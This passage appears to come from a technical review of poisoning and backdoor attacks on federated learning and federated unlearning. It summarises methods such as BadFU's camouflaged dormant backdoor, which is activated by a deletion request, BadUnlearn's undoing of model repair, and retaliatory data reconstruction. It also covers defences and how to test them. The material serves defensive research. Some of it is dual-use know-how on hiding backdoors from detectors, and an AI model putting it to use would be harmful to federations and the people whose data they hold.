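FedMUA's success rate counts any wrong label, including the model's ordinary mistakes, which could make adversarial training look worse than it is. This hardly mattered in the undefended experiments, because Chen and colleagues apparently chose targets that the model classified correctly. On the credit records, unlearning without an attack left only about 1% of targets misclassified, although the model was wrong about 44% of people overall. But an adversarially trained model makes more mistakes on clean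 inputs. Zizzo and colleagues' federated CIFAR-10 model, for example, had 70% clean accuracy. If the defended model here misclassified 30% of the targets before any attack, FedMUA would have had to change only half of the remaining predictions to reach 65%. Adversarial training would then have cut the attack's real success rate from 89% to 50%. Reporting how many targets the defended model misclassifies without an attack would settle this.

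### Two other defences

The second defence in the comparison was FADngs, an anomaly-detection method in which clients learn representations that separate different kinds of data more sharply, making unusual data easier to spot. It reduced FedMUA's success rate by 20% on average, and Chen and colleagues say it did better than adversarial training. That seems inconsistent with adversarial training's fall from 89% to 65%, which is more than 20% in both absolute and relative terms. Either the adversarial training test started from a lower rate, in which case its effect was smaller than 24 points, or the 20% averages over weak and strong settings of FADngs while the 65% comes from a very high share of adversarial samples.

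Chen and colleagues propose a defence that runs on the server. They noticed that malicious clients send larger gradients than honest ones, especially in the early rounds of unlearning, so the server flags unusually large gradients and multiplies them by a factor λ. With λ = 0.1, the attack's success rate was 35% on Purchase, 15% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10, an average fall of about 53 points. The defence also takes little computation, since the server only has to compare gradient sizes.

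However, the flagging rule is rather closely suited to the conditions of the experiment. As described, it treats every gradient above the upper quartile as malicious, so it flags about a quarter of the clients in every round, whether or not they are attackers. With two attackers among 10 or 20 clients, this does little harm. The data were also IID, so honest clients had no reason to send large gradients. Hospitals with unusual patients would send large gradients, and the server would shrink their contributions to a tenth. An attacker that knew the rule could send smaller gradients over more rounds, as in the gradual attacks on robust aggregation.

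### Why adversarial training does little here

The most likely reason is that adversarial training prepares a model for changes to its input, whereas unlearning changes the model. The adversarial training objective limits the worst-case loss only for the parameters $\theta$ that training produces. FedMUA leaves the victim's input unchanged but replaces $\theta$ with new parameters $\theta_u$, so the objective doesn't cover the victim's resulting loss, $L(\theta_u, x_t, y_t)$.

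A linear classifier shows how a robust prediction can fail in this way. With weights $w = (2, 0)$, the input $x = (0.3, 0.2)$ with label +1 has a margin of 0.6. An attack with a maximum-norm budget of 0.2 can lower the margin by at most 0.4, to 0.2, so it cannot change the prediction. If an unlearning request then moves the weights to $(0.5, -1)$, the margin of the unaltered input becomes 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, and the classifier gets it wrong.

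The example also suggests why adversarial training might help a little. The change in the weights has to lower the margin by more than 0.6 to fool this classifier. If the margin had been 0.2, a third of that change would have been enough. Training that pushes inputs further from the boundary should therefore make a model somewhat harder to fool by changing its weights, although nobody designed it for that purpose.

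The altered examples are also unlike the adversarial examples that clients train on, because FedMUA moves one image most of the way to another. By the calculation used earlier for blended triggers, two unrelated images differ by about 85/255 per pixel on average, more than ten times the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

This explanation fits the result, but Chen and colleagues didn't test it. They report that adversarial training is ineffective but don't discuss why. They also leave out details that would help to judge the explanation, including the perturbation budget, the number of PGD steps and whether the malicious clients also trained adversarially.

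Chen and colleagues don't say whether the honest clients in their tests trained on clean data or adversarial examples once unlearning started, which is the most important omission. FedEraser has the remaining clients train briefly so that it can adjust their stored updates. If they do this on clean data, the model may lose some of its robustness before the attack has finished. The attackers in *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening* needed only five rounds of clean training to remove most of a model's robustness. If the clients keep making adversarial examples, they make them using the model as it changes, which gives the defence a better chance.

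Adversarial training also makes it harder to remove an example correctly. An example ordinarily affects the model through its own gradient, but in adversarial training it acts through the perturbation that the client found for it, which depends on the parameters at the time. An estimate of its influence therefore has to include how the worst perturbation would shift as the parameters change. *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), a survey of attacks and machine unlearning, describes MUter, a method that makes this correction for adversarially trained models. FedEraser and KNOT were not designed to account for this shift. No later study seems to have repeated the test with either kind of unlearning, so most of the evidence in this area comes from Chen and colleagues' single figure.

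### BadFU and the sleeping backdoor

A server could block FedMUA by letting clients delete only records they trained on. For instance, each client could send a cryptographic fingerprint of every record before training, which would let the server check deletion requests without seeing the data. Lu and colleagues designed their attack, BadFU, to pass this check by deleting only data that was used in training.

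The malicious client adds two sets of images to its ordinary data. The backdoor images carry a trigger and have the target class as their label. The camouflage images carry the same trigger but keep their correct labels. The client trains honestly on everything, so its loss is

$$L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{backdoor}} + L_{\text{camouflage}}$$

Training on the backdoor images makes the model respond to the trigger, but training on the camouflage images counteracts this, so the backdoor stays mostly inactive. After training, the client asks the server to unlearn the camouflage images, which leaves only the effect of the backdoor images.

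Lu and colleagues tested this with five clients, one of them malicious. The data were non-IID, with 70% of each client's data coming from a few classes, and the attacker held most of the target class. The trigger was a small patch in the corner of the image. The table gives the backdoor's success rate.

| Dataset and network | Before deletion | After retraining | After FedEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
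| MNIST, two-layer network | 24.08% | 96.95% | 90.36% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 19.87% | 91.96% | 68.55% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.55% | 99.32% | 90.76% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11.33% | 91.02% | 49.23% |

Retraining from scratch activated the backdoor most fully because it removes all of the camouflage, while FedEraser's approximation leaves some in place. After retraining, the ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped only from 84.8% to 83.9%. Deletion requests from an honest client lowered the backdoor's success rate from 21.55% to 10.22%.

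The backdoor is already partly active before deletion in these runs. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, the table gives a success rate of 21.55%, while ordinary mistakes would account for only about 2%. A tester who knew the trigger would notice, but the attacker can hide the backdoor better. Doubling the number of camouflage images relative to backdoor images brought the success rate before deletion below 20% without weakening the backdoor afterwards. With a different non-IID split of CIFAR-10, the rate was 5.65% before deletion and 98.15% after retraining.

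The study tested the median, the trimmed mean and Neural Cleanse, which searches a finished model for a small trigger that sends images to one class. On CIFAR-10, the median and the trimmed mean held the attack's success rate to about 7% before the deletion, but it then rose to 96.3% with the median and 77.0% with the trimmed mean. Robust aggregation thus made the attack less visible without stopping it. Neural Cleanse flags a class when its score falls below −2. It missed the real target class in the dormant model, which scored −0.12, and wrongly flagged a class in a clean model, which scored −2.24. It also missed an ordinary, active backdoor, which suggests that it works poorly on federated models in general.

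### Whether honest clients could keep the backdoor asleep

Lu and colleagues did not test adversarial training, but their camouflage images, which carry the true trigger and correct labels, are exactly what one strong form of it would use. FLIP's honest clients train on such images with an estimated trigger. The attacker's camouflage therefore acts as a defence for the federation until the deletion request removes it.

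Honest clients could reduce the effect of the deletion by adding correctly labelled stamped images of their own, which the attacker has no right to delete. If the attacker contributes 800 backdoor images and 800 camouflage images, half of the triggered training images carry the target label before the deletion, and all of them do afterwards. If honest clients add 2,000 correctly labelled stamped images, the share rises only from 22% to 29%.

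Honest clients don't know the trigger, and they would have to search for it while the backdoor is inactive. Neural Cleanse failed to find it, and FLIP may fail too because it searches in a similar way. Searching during the unlearning may work better. When the server retrains without the camouflage, the backdoor is no longer hidden as it forms, and this is the ordinary problem that FLIP was built for. If one client in five is an attacker and honest training removes half of the backdoor per round, the earlier formula predicts that the backdoor will settle at roughly a third of full strength. Unlearning methods that adjust the model in a few steps would leave honest clients less time.

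Lu and colleagues also tried a trigger blended faintly into the whole image, which ordinary PGD training is better suited to defend against than the patch. The blended trigger worked 70.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 after retraining.

Newer attacks make the trigger harder to estimate. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacks centrally trained models with a backdoor whose samples all keep their correct labels. One neural network generates a different faint trigger for every image, and another generates camouflage images whose training gradients point in the opposite direction to the gradient that would teach the backdoor. These gradients cancel out until the attacker deletes some of the camouflage images. FLIP looks for one pattern that works on many images, so it may well miss these triggers. Small PGD perturbations look more promising because the triggers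 are faint and smooth, but testing this would first require adapting the attack to a federated setting.

RobustFU, an existing defence, comes close to the idea of giving honest clients extra samples during unlearning. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) says that RobustFU generates "conflict samples" and reweights updates to resist adversarial unlearning requests. The remaining clients receive these samples while they retrain. According to the explanation above, this is the right time to provide them, because the training then responds to the model that the deletion produces.

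Lu and colleagues suggest screening the requests instead. The server could compare the data a client wants to delete with typical training data, and reject or clean suspicious requests. A patch in the corner of every image would stand out. But the server in federated learning isn't supposed to see the images, so this defence would need a way to run the check on the client's side without trusting the client.

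### Attacks on the repair of a poisoned model

Operators also use unlearning as a remedy, removing the malicious clients they have identified and having the server rebuild the model without those clients' influence. FedRecover reduces the clients' work in this process. The server estimates most client updates from stored ones and requests exact updates from the remaining clients only in some rounds. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, point out that some of the remaining clients may also be malicious and may have behaved well during training to avoid removal.

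Their attack, BadUnlearn, tries to bring the repaired model back to the poisoned one. If $w^{\#}$ is the poisoned model, each malicious client sends

$$w^{\#} - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w^{\#})$$

and chooses the number $\epsilon$ so that the server's aggregate ends up as close to $w^{\#}$ as possible. The experiments used MNIST and 100 clients. The server removed 20 malicious clients after training, and a fifth of the remaining 80 then attacked the repair. The table gives the share of clean test images misclassified, so lower is better for the defender.

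| | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model before repair | 23% | 41% | 20% |
| FedRecover, honest clients | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| FedRecover under BadUnlearn | 24% | 39% | 23% |
| UnlearnGuard-Dist under BadUnlearn | 7% | 14% | 14% |
| UnlearnGuard-Dir under BadUnlearn | 6% | 9% | 6% |

BadUnlearn undid essentially the whole repair. With plain averaging, it also restored a backdoor, which worked 98% of the time after an attacked repair and never after a repair without the attack. With the median and trimmed mean, BadUnlearn had no backdoor to restore because the original attack had not put one in the model.

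UnlearnGuard, the defence in the last two rows, relies more heavily on the stored history. The server estimates each client's update from what the client sent during the original training and corrects for how far the model has moved since. It accepts the estimate if it is consistent with the client's recent stored updates, and otherwise requests an exact update from the client. UnlearnGuard-Dist checks the distance between updates, and UnlearnGuard-Dir checks their direction.

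As printed, the directional check accepts an estimate if its greatest cosine similarity to a recent stored update is no larger than the greatest similarity between any two stored updates. The formula doesn't exclude comparing a stored update with itself, which gives a similarity of 1, so every estimate passes. If the code follows the formula, the server stops requesting anything from clients after the first five rounds. That would explain the good results, because malicious clients would have almost no chance to interfere. The defence would also depend on those clients having behaved well during training, when they supplied the history. Storing that history took up to 200 GB, even for MNIST.

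BadUnlearn is a form of model poisoning, so adversarial training on honest clients doesn't limit what the attackers send, and Wang and colleagues didn't test adversarial training against it. The attack matters more for methods that assume the malicious clients have already gone, such as the one in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026). The "adversarial updates" in that title are used to remove the influence of past attackers and are unrelated to training on adversarial examples.

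### Retaliation against clients who leave

Unlearning also exposes the client that requests it. Sheng, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage*, consider another client that retaliates because it resents the interruption unlearning causes. This client has copies of the global model from before and after unlearning, and the difference between them contains information about the deleted data.

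The attacker simulates training and unlearning on its own machine and uses the results to train a classifier that recognises deleted records from the two models' outputs. It then generates random records, keeps those that the classifier recognises as deleted, and refines them. With these reconstructions it can do one of two things. It can train on them heavily, so that the global model learns the deleted data again. Or it can train to get them wrong, by minimising

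$$L(\text{own data}) - \lambda\, L(\text{reconstructed data})$$

On Purchase100, a version of the shopping data with 100 classes, a fully retrained model classified 57.8% of the departed client's records correctly. The first attack raised this to 97.5%, so the deletion had largely failed. The second lowered it to 49.7%, while accuracy on other people's records dropped only from 63.7% to 61.9%. RobustFU didn't prevent either attack. With it, accuracy on the departed client's records was 61.6% after unlearning, 98.0% after the first attack and 54.2% after the second.

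The evidence for the attacks comes from tables of yes-or-no features, such as whether someone bought a product. Sheng and colleagues showed that the two models also leak information about deleted images, but they didn't carry out the revenge on image data. Nobody seems to have examined how adversarial training would affect the attacks. The attacker's classifier works from the models' outputs, and adversarial training changes how confident those outputs are on training data, so it could make deleted records easier or harder to recognise.

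## Testing the defence and counting its costs

Published results depend so much on the attack, the data and the other defences in place that an operator considering adversarial training should test it on their own system. The first step is to specify precisely the attack and the success rate that the defence should lower. For example, the operator could measure the share of test images from other classes that the model assigns to class 3 when they carry a 3 × 3 checkerboard, with two of 40 clients malicious in every round. The operator should choose both the measure and the reduction that would justify the costs before testing, because with several measures to choose from, one will often improve by chance.

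### Comparing four systems

The operator then trains four systems: one with no defence, one with adversarial training alone, one with robust aggregation alone, and one with both. The operator trains each system once with the attack and once without it. The run without the attack gives the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model and the rate at which ordinary mistakes look like successful attacks. The results in this table are invented.

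| System | Success rate under attack | Apparent success without an attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90% | 2% | 86% |
| Adversarial training alone | 90% | 3% | 78% |
| Robust aggregation alone | 22% | 2% | 84% |
| Both | 22% | 3% | 76% |

Adding adversarial training leaves the success rate unchanged with both plain averaging and robust aggregation, and lowers clean accuracy by eight points each time. The combined defence cuts the success rate by 68 points, but this reduction comes entirely from robust aggregation, which can't be seen from the first and last rows without the middle ones.

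Those two differences may not match in a real test. Adversarial training could help under plain averaging but do harm under the median, for instance if only some clients have enough computing power for it and their updates drift away from the rest.

Few published experiments allow this comparison. Zizzo and colleagues used adversarial training in all their tests of aggregation rules, so they have no results for robust aggregation alone. Chen and colleagues tested federated adversarial training against FedMUA but reported only an average over several aggregation rules. *SoK* evaluates data poisoning and model poisoning in one framework, so it could be a good starting point for a fuller test.

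All four systems should use the same random seeds, so that for each seed they share initial parameters, data split, malicious clients, client selection order and attack targets. Suppose five seeds produced the last two rows of the table (again with invented numbers).

| Success rate by seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation alone | 12% | 35% | 20% | 28% | 15% | 22% |
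| Both | 14% | 33% | 21% | 26% | 16% | 22% |

The success rate varies by 23 points between seeds, but adding adversarial training never changes it by more than two points within a seed. Comparing the runs with and without adversarial training in five pairs, one per seed, gives an estimated effect of zero with a 95% margin of about 2 points. Treating the ten runs as unrelated would widen the margin to about 13 points, too wide to rule out a useful effect. A fifth system trained on random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations would show whether the direction of the perturbations matters.

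### Attackers who know the defence

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 papers on defences against federated poisoning and found that about 40% relied on simple attacks for testing, such as flipped labels or random noise. They then tested a stronger attack on FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates are too far from the prediction. Their malicious clients compute the same prediction and add a perturbation about as large as the average prediction error. On MNIST with federated averaging, FLDetector had made no mistakes in an easier test, but it missed every malicious client that used the new attack. The attack also led FLDetector to remove honest clients, up to 62% of them in one Fashion-MNIST run.

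The equivalent attacker against adversarial training simulates the honest clients' training and looks for a trigger that survives it, as A3FL does. The operator should adapt the attack to each of the four systems and report the strongest result for each, because an attack tuned only against plain averaging makes the other three look safer than they are.

The length of training also affects how much damage an attack can do. Khan and colleagues describe an attack that lowered MNIST accuracy from 96% to 81% over 2,000 rounds of a slow algorithm in which clients send one gradient per round. Federated averaging reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered that only to 96%. Adversarial training tends to converge more slowly than ordinary training, so it may give an attacker more rounds. A comparison after equal numbers of rounds would miss this, so it makes sense to also compare the systems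 once each has reached its final accuracy.

### Stronger PGD with restarts

An operator who also wants protection against evasion, or who worries about attacks on robustness itself, has to measure robust accuracy with a stronger attack than the one used in training. PGD with restarts runs the attack from several random starting points, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly every time. If a single run had a 5% chance of finding an existing adversarial example, 40 runs would have an 87% chance.

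A weak test can make a model look much more robust than it is. When Zizzo and colleagues tested on FE-MNIST with 100 steps and 40 restarts, robust accuracy dropped by 10–20%. Their best federated model had scored 33.69% on the weaker test, so this drop would leave it at roughly 14–24% if they mean percentage points, or 27–30% if they mean a relative drop. An operator who required the model to withstand one attack in three would have approved it after the weaker test and rejected it after the stronger one.

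The drop affected every model trained on FE-MNIST, including the centralised one, so federated averaging can't fully explain it. The step size may also contribute. With a budget of 0.3, a pixel that starts at one end of the permitted range has to move 0.6 to reach the other, but the 40 steps of 0.01 used in training move it at most 0.4. If starting points are evenly spread, a third of the pixels start too far from a given end to reach it in 40 steps. At the same step size, 100 steps are enough for all of them.

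More PGD steps don't help when a model masks its gradients, so the operator should add an attack that doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) used AutoAttack on face-recognition networks in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*.

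### Realistic attackers, data and deletions

Many experiments make 10% to 40% of clients malicious, far above the levels that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic on phones, which are 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from about 300,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds. Under plain averaging, an untargeted attack did serious damage when 20% of clients were malicious but had no effect when fewer than 2% were.

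How often malicious clients appear explains much of this. When 20% of clients are malicious, an average round includes ten of them, but at 0.01%, one would appear in only seven or eight of the 1,500 rounds. A backdoor may need fewer appearances than that, so the result doesn't rule one out. An operator with many clients should still test at a realistic share as well as a high one. If the attack already fails against the undefended system at the realistic share, there is nothing for adversarial training to improve.

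The dataset can also make a defence look better than it is. Khan and colleagues found that an attack by 20% of clients on the trimmed mean lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST, but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. About half of the papers in their survey used IID data, and even the non-IID tests may be too easy, depending on how they split the data. One popular method sorts clients into groups whose members have similar data. Another draws each client's mix of classes separately from a Dirichlet distribution. At their most skewed settings on Fashion-MNIST, the two methods gave similar accuracy without an attack (84% and 86%). Under the same attack on the trimmed mean, accuracy was 75% with the grouped split and 59% with the Dirichlet split. This is probably because malicious updates are harder to spot when all the honest ones differ.

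If the operator accepts deletion requests, each of the four trained systems should also process an honest request and, from the same saved model, a malicious one. The difference between the two results is the effect of the attack. Chen and colleagues report both results, and the error after an honest request isn't always negligible. On the Purchase data with KNOT and plain averaging, unlearning alone left 15% of the targets misclassified, compared with 95% after the attack. Robust accuracy also needs to be measured again after unlearning, in case the clients' retraining has weakened it.

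### What the updates reveal

Adversarial training may make it easier to reconstruct clients' data from their updates. Zhang, Chen and Li (2022) demonstrated this in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, using an attack in which the server reads a client's gradients but otherwise follows the protocol.

Reconstruction is normally difficult because a gradient averages over a whole batch. The attack gets around this by looking at the network's last layer. Let $r_i$ be the features of image $i$ (the inputs to that layer), $y_i$ its label, and $p_{j,y_i}$ the probability that the model gives to label $y_i$ for image $j$. If no other image in the batch has the same label, the gradient for that label's weights is proportional to

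$$-(1-p_{i,y_i})\,r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} p_{j,y_i}\, r_j$$

The first term contains the features the attacker wants, and the rest is interference from other images. Adversarial examples make the model less confident in the correct label, which strengthens the first term. Suppose a batch has two images, and the model gives the first image's label a probability of 0.3 on the first image and 0.2 on the second. The gradient is then proportional to $-0.7r_1 + 0.2r_2$, so it comes mostly from the first image. If a confident model gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two images would contribute equally.

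The attacker then searches for an image that produces the recovered features. This search also works better on adversarially trained networks, where it gives recognisable pictures instead of the meaningless patterns it gives on ordinary networks. The recovered image is the adversarial version of the client's image, which looks almost the same as the original.

With batches of 256 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-18, the attack recovered the features of about 3,500 of 5,000 images almost perfectly after adversarial training, compared with fewer than 1,000 after ordinary training. These counts use the best result for each image across five batches. Recovery improved as the perturbation budget in training grew, so a defender who raises the budget to cover a larger trigger may also increase the leak.

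The attack requires that the client take only one training step before sending its update and that no two images in a batch share a label. Many federations don't meet these conditions. In a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 58 would share a label with another image. In a batch of 64 from CIFAR-10's ten classes, practically all would.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, are more reassuring about gradient attacks in general. The most practical kind of attack performed poorly in their tests, and larger batches and several local training steps weakened it further. However, they didn't set out to study adversarial training, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists newer attacks that handle large batches or combine leaks from many rounds.

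Torp and colleagues give another reason to expect a conflict between privacy and robustness. They studied attacks that reconstruct faces from a finished, centrally trained network. Training a network to rely on fragile features, the reverse of adversarial training, reduced the rate of successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. They suggest that robust models may be inherently less private. But their main experiments only made networks less robust than usual, so we can't tell from them how much adversarial training would raise the 84% rate.

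Secure aggregation would block the attack by Zhang, Chen and Li, but it is hard to combine with most robust aggregation rules. The system with both defences may therefore be the worst of the four for privacy. An operator with sensitive data should run a reconstruction attack on it, using the batch size and number of local steps that the clients will use.

### Clients who benefit less

Average accuracy can hide large differences between clients. Only 4% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed reported results for individual clients. In their own test on handwritten characters, an attack on the trimmed mean lowered the global model's accuracy from 82% to 66%, and accuracy was below 66% for most clients.

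Adversarial training also seems to benefit clients unevenly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Kim and colleagues, federated adversarial training gave an average robust accuracy of 42.7%, with a standard deviation of 11 points across clients, compared with 6 points for clean accuracy. If each client had 250 test images, chance alone would produce a spread of about 3 points in robust accuracy, so most of the variation between clients would be real. If robust accuracy were roughly normally distributed, one client in six would be below 32%.

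Clients for whom the model is already inaccurate often gain least from adversarial training. Zizzo and colleagues found on FE-MNIST that clients with lower clean accuracy tended to have lower robust accuracy too. Label skew probably contributes, as Zhang and colleagues argued in their work on DBFAT. Clients may also face different kinds of attack, and *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* calls it an open question whether federated adversarial training can give each client the robustness it needs.

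Robust aggregation can add to the inequality by discarding honest clients with unusual data. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that such a client may lose payments, reputation and chances to take part. A hospital with rare cases could bear the full burden of adversarial training and have little influence on the model. The operator should therefore report results for the worst tenth of clients under each of the four systems, and how often the server rejects each honest client.

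### When a lower success rate is worth the lost accuracy

Let $e$ be the error rate on clean inputs, $a$ the attack success rate, and $q$ the expected share of inputs that carry the trigger. If an ordinary mistake costs 1 and a successful attack costs $C$, the expected loss per input is

$$(1-q)\,e + q\,C\,a$$

On CIFAR-10, for example, FLIP's client training without the rejection threshold lowered the backdoor's success rate from 84.7% to 52.5% but raised the error rate from 22.2% to 24.7%. Suppose a successful attack does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

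| Triggered inputs per 1,000 | Loss without the defence | Loss with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 222.0 | 247.0 |
| 1 | 238.7 | 257.3 |
| 4 | 288.9 | 288.0 |
| 10 | 389.2 | 349.5 |

The defence breaks even when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.247-0.222}{20 \times (0.847-0.525)} \approx 0.0039$$

or at about four triggered inputs per 1,000. If attacks are rarer than that, the extra mistakes on clean inputs cost more than the attacks that the defence prevents.

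For poisoning, $q$ is likely to be small because it is the product of two probabilities. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone has planted a backdoor, and that the attacker would then use it on one input in 1,000. Then $q$ is 0.002%, nearly 200 times below the break-even point. The defence would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did about 3,900 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which could be true of a missed stop sign but is very unlikely for a mislabelled holiday photograph.

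The break-even point also depends on how far the operator trusts the measured reduction. If an adaptive attacker would halve that reduction, attacks must be about twice as common for the defence to break even. The break-even point also doubles for a client that loses five points of clean accuracy instead of 2.5, so the same defence can be worthwhile for only some members of a federation. An operator who would use robust aggregation anyway should compare robust aggregation alone with both defences together. In the invented results above, adding adversarial training to robust aggregation doesn't lower the attack success rate, so it doesn't break even however common attacks are.
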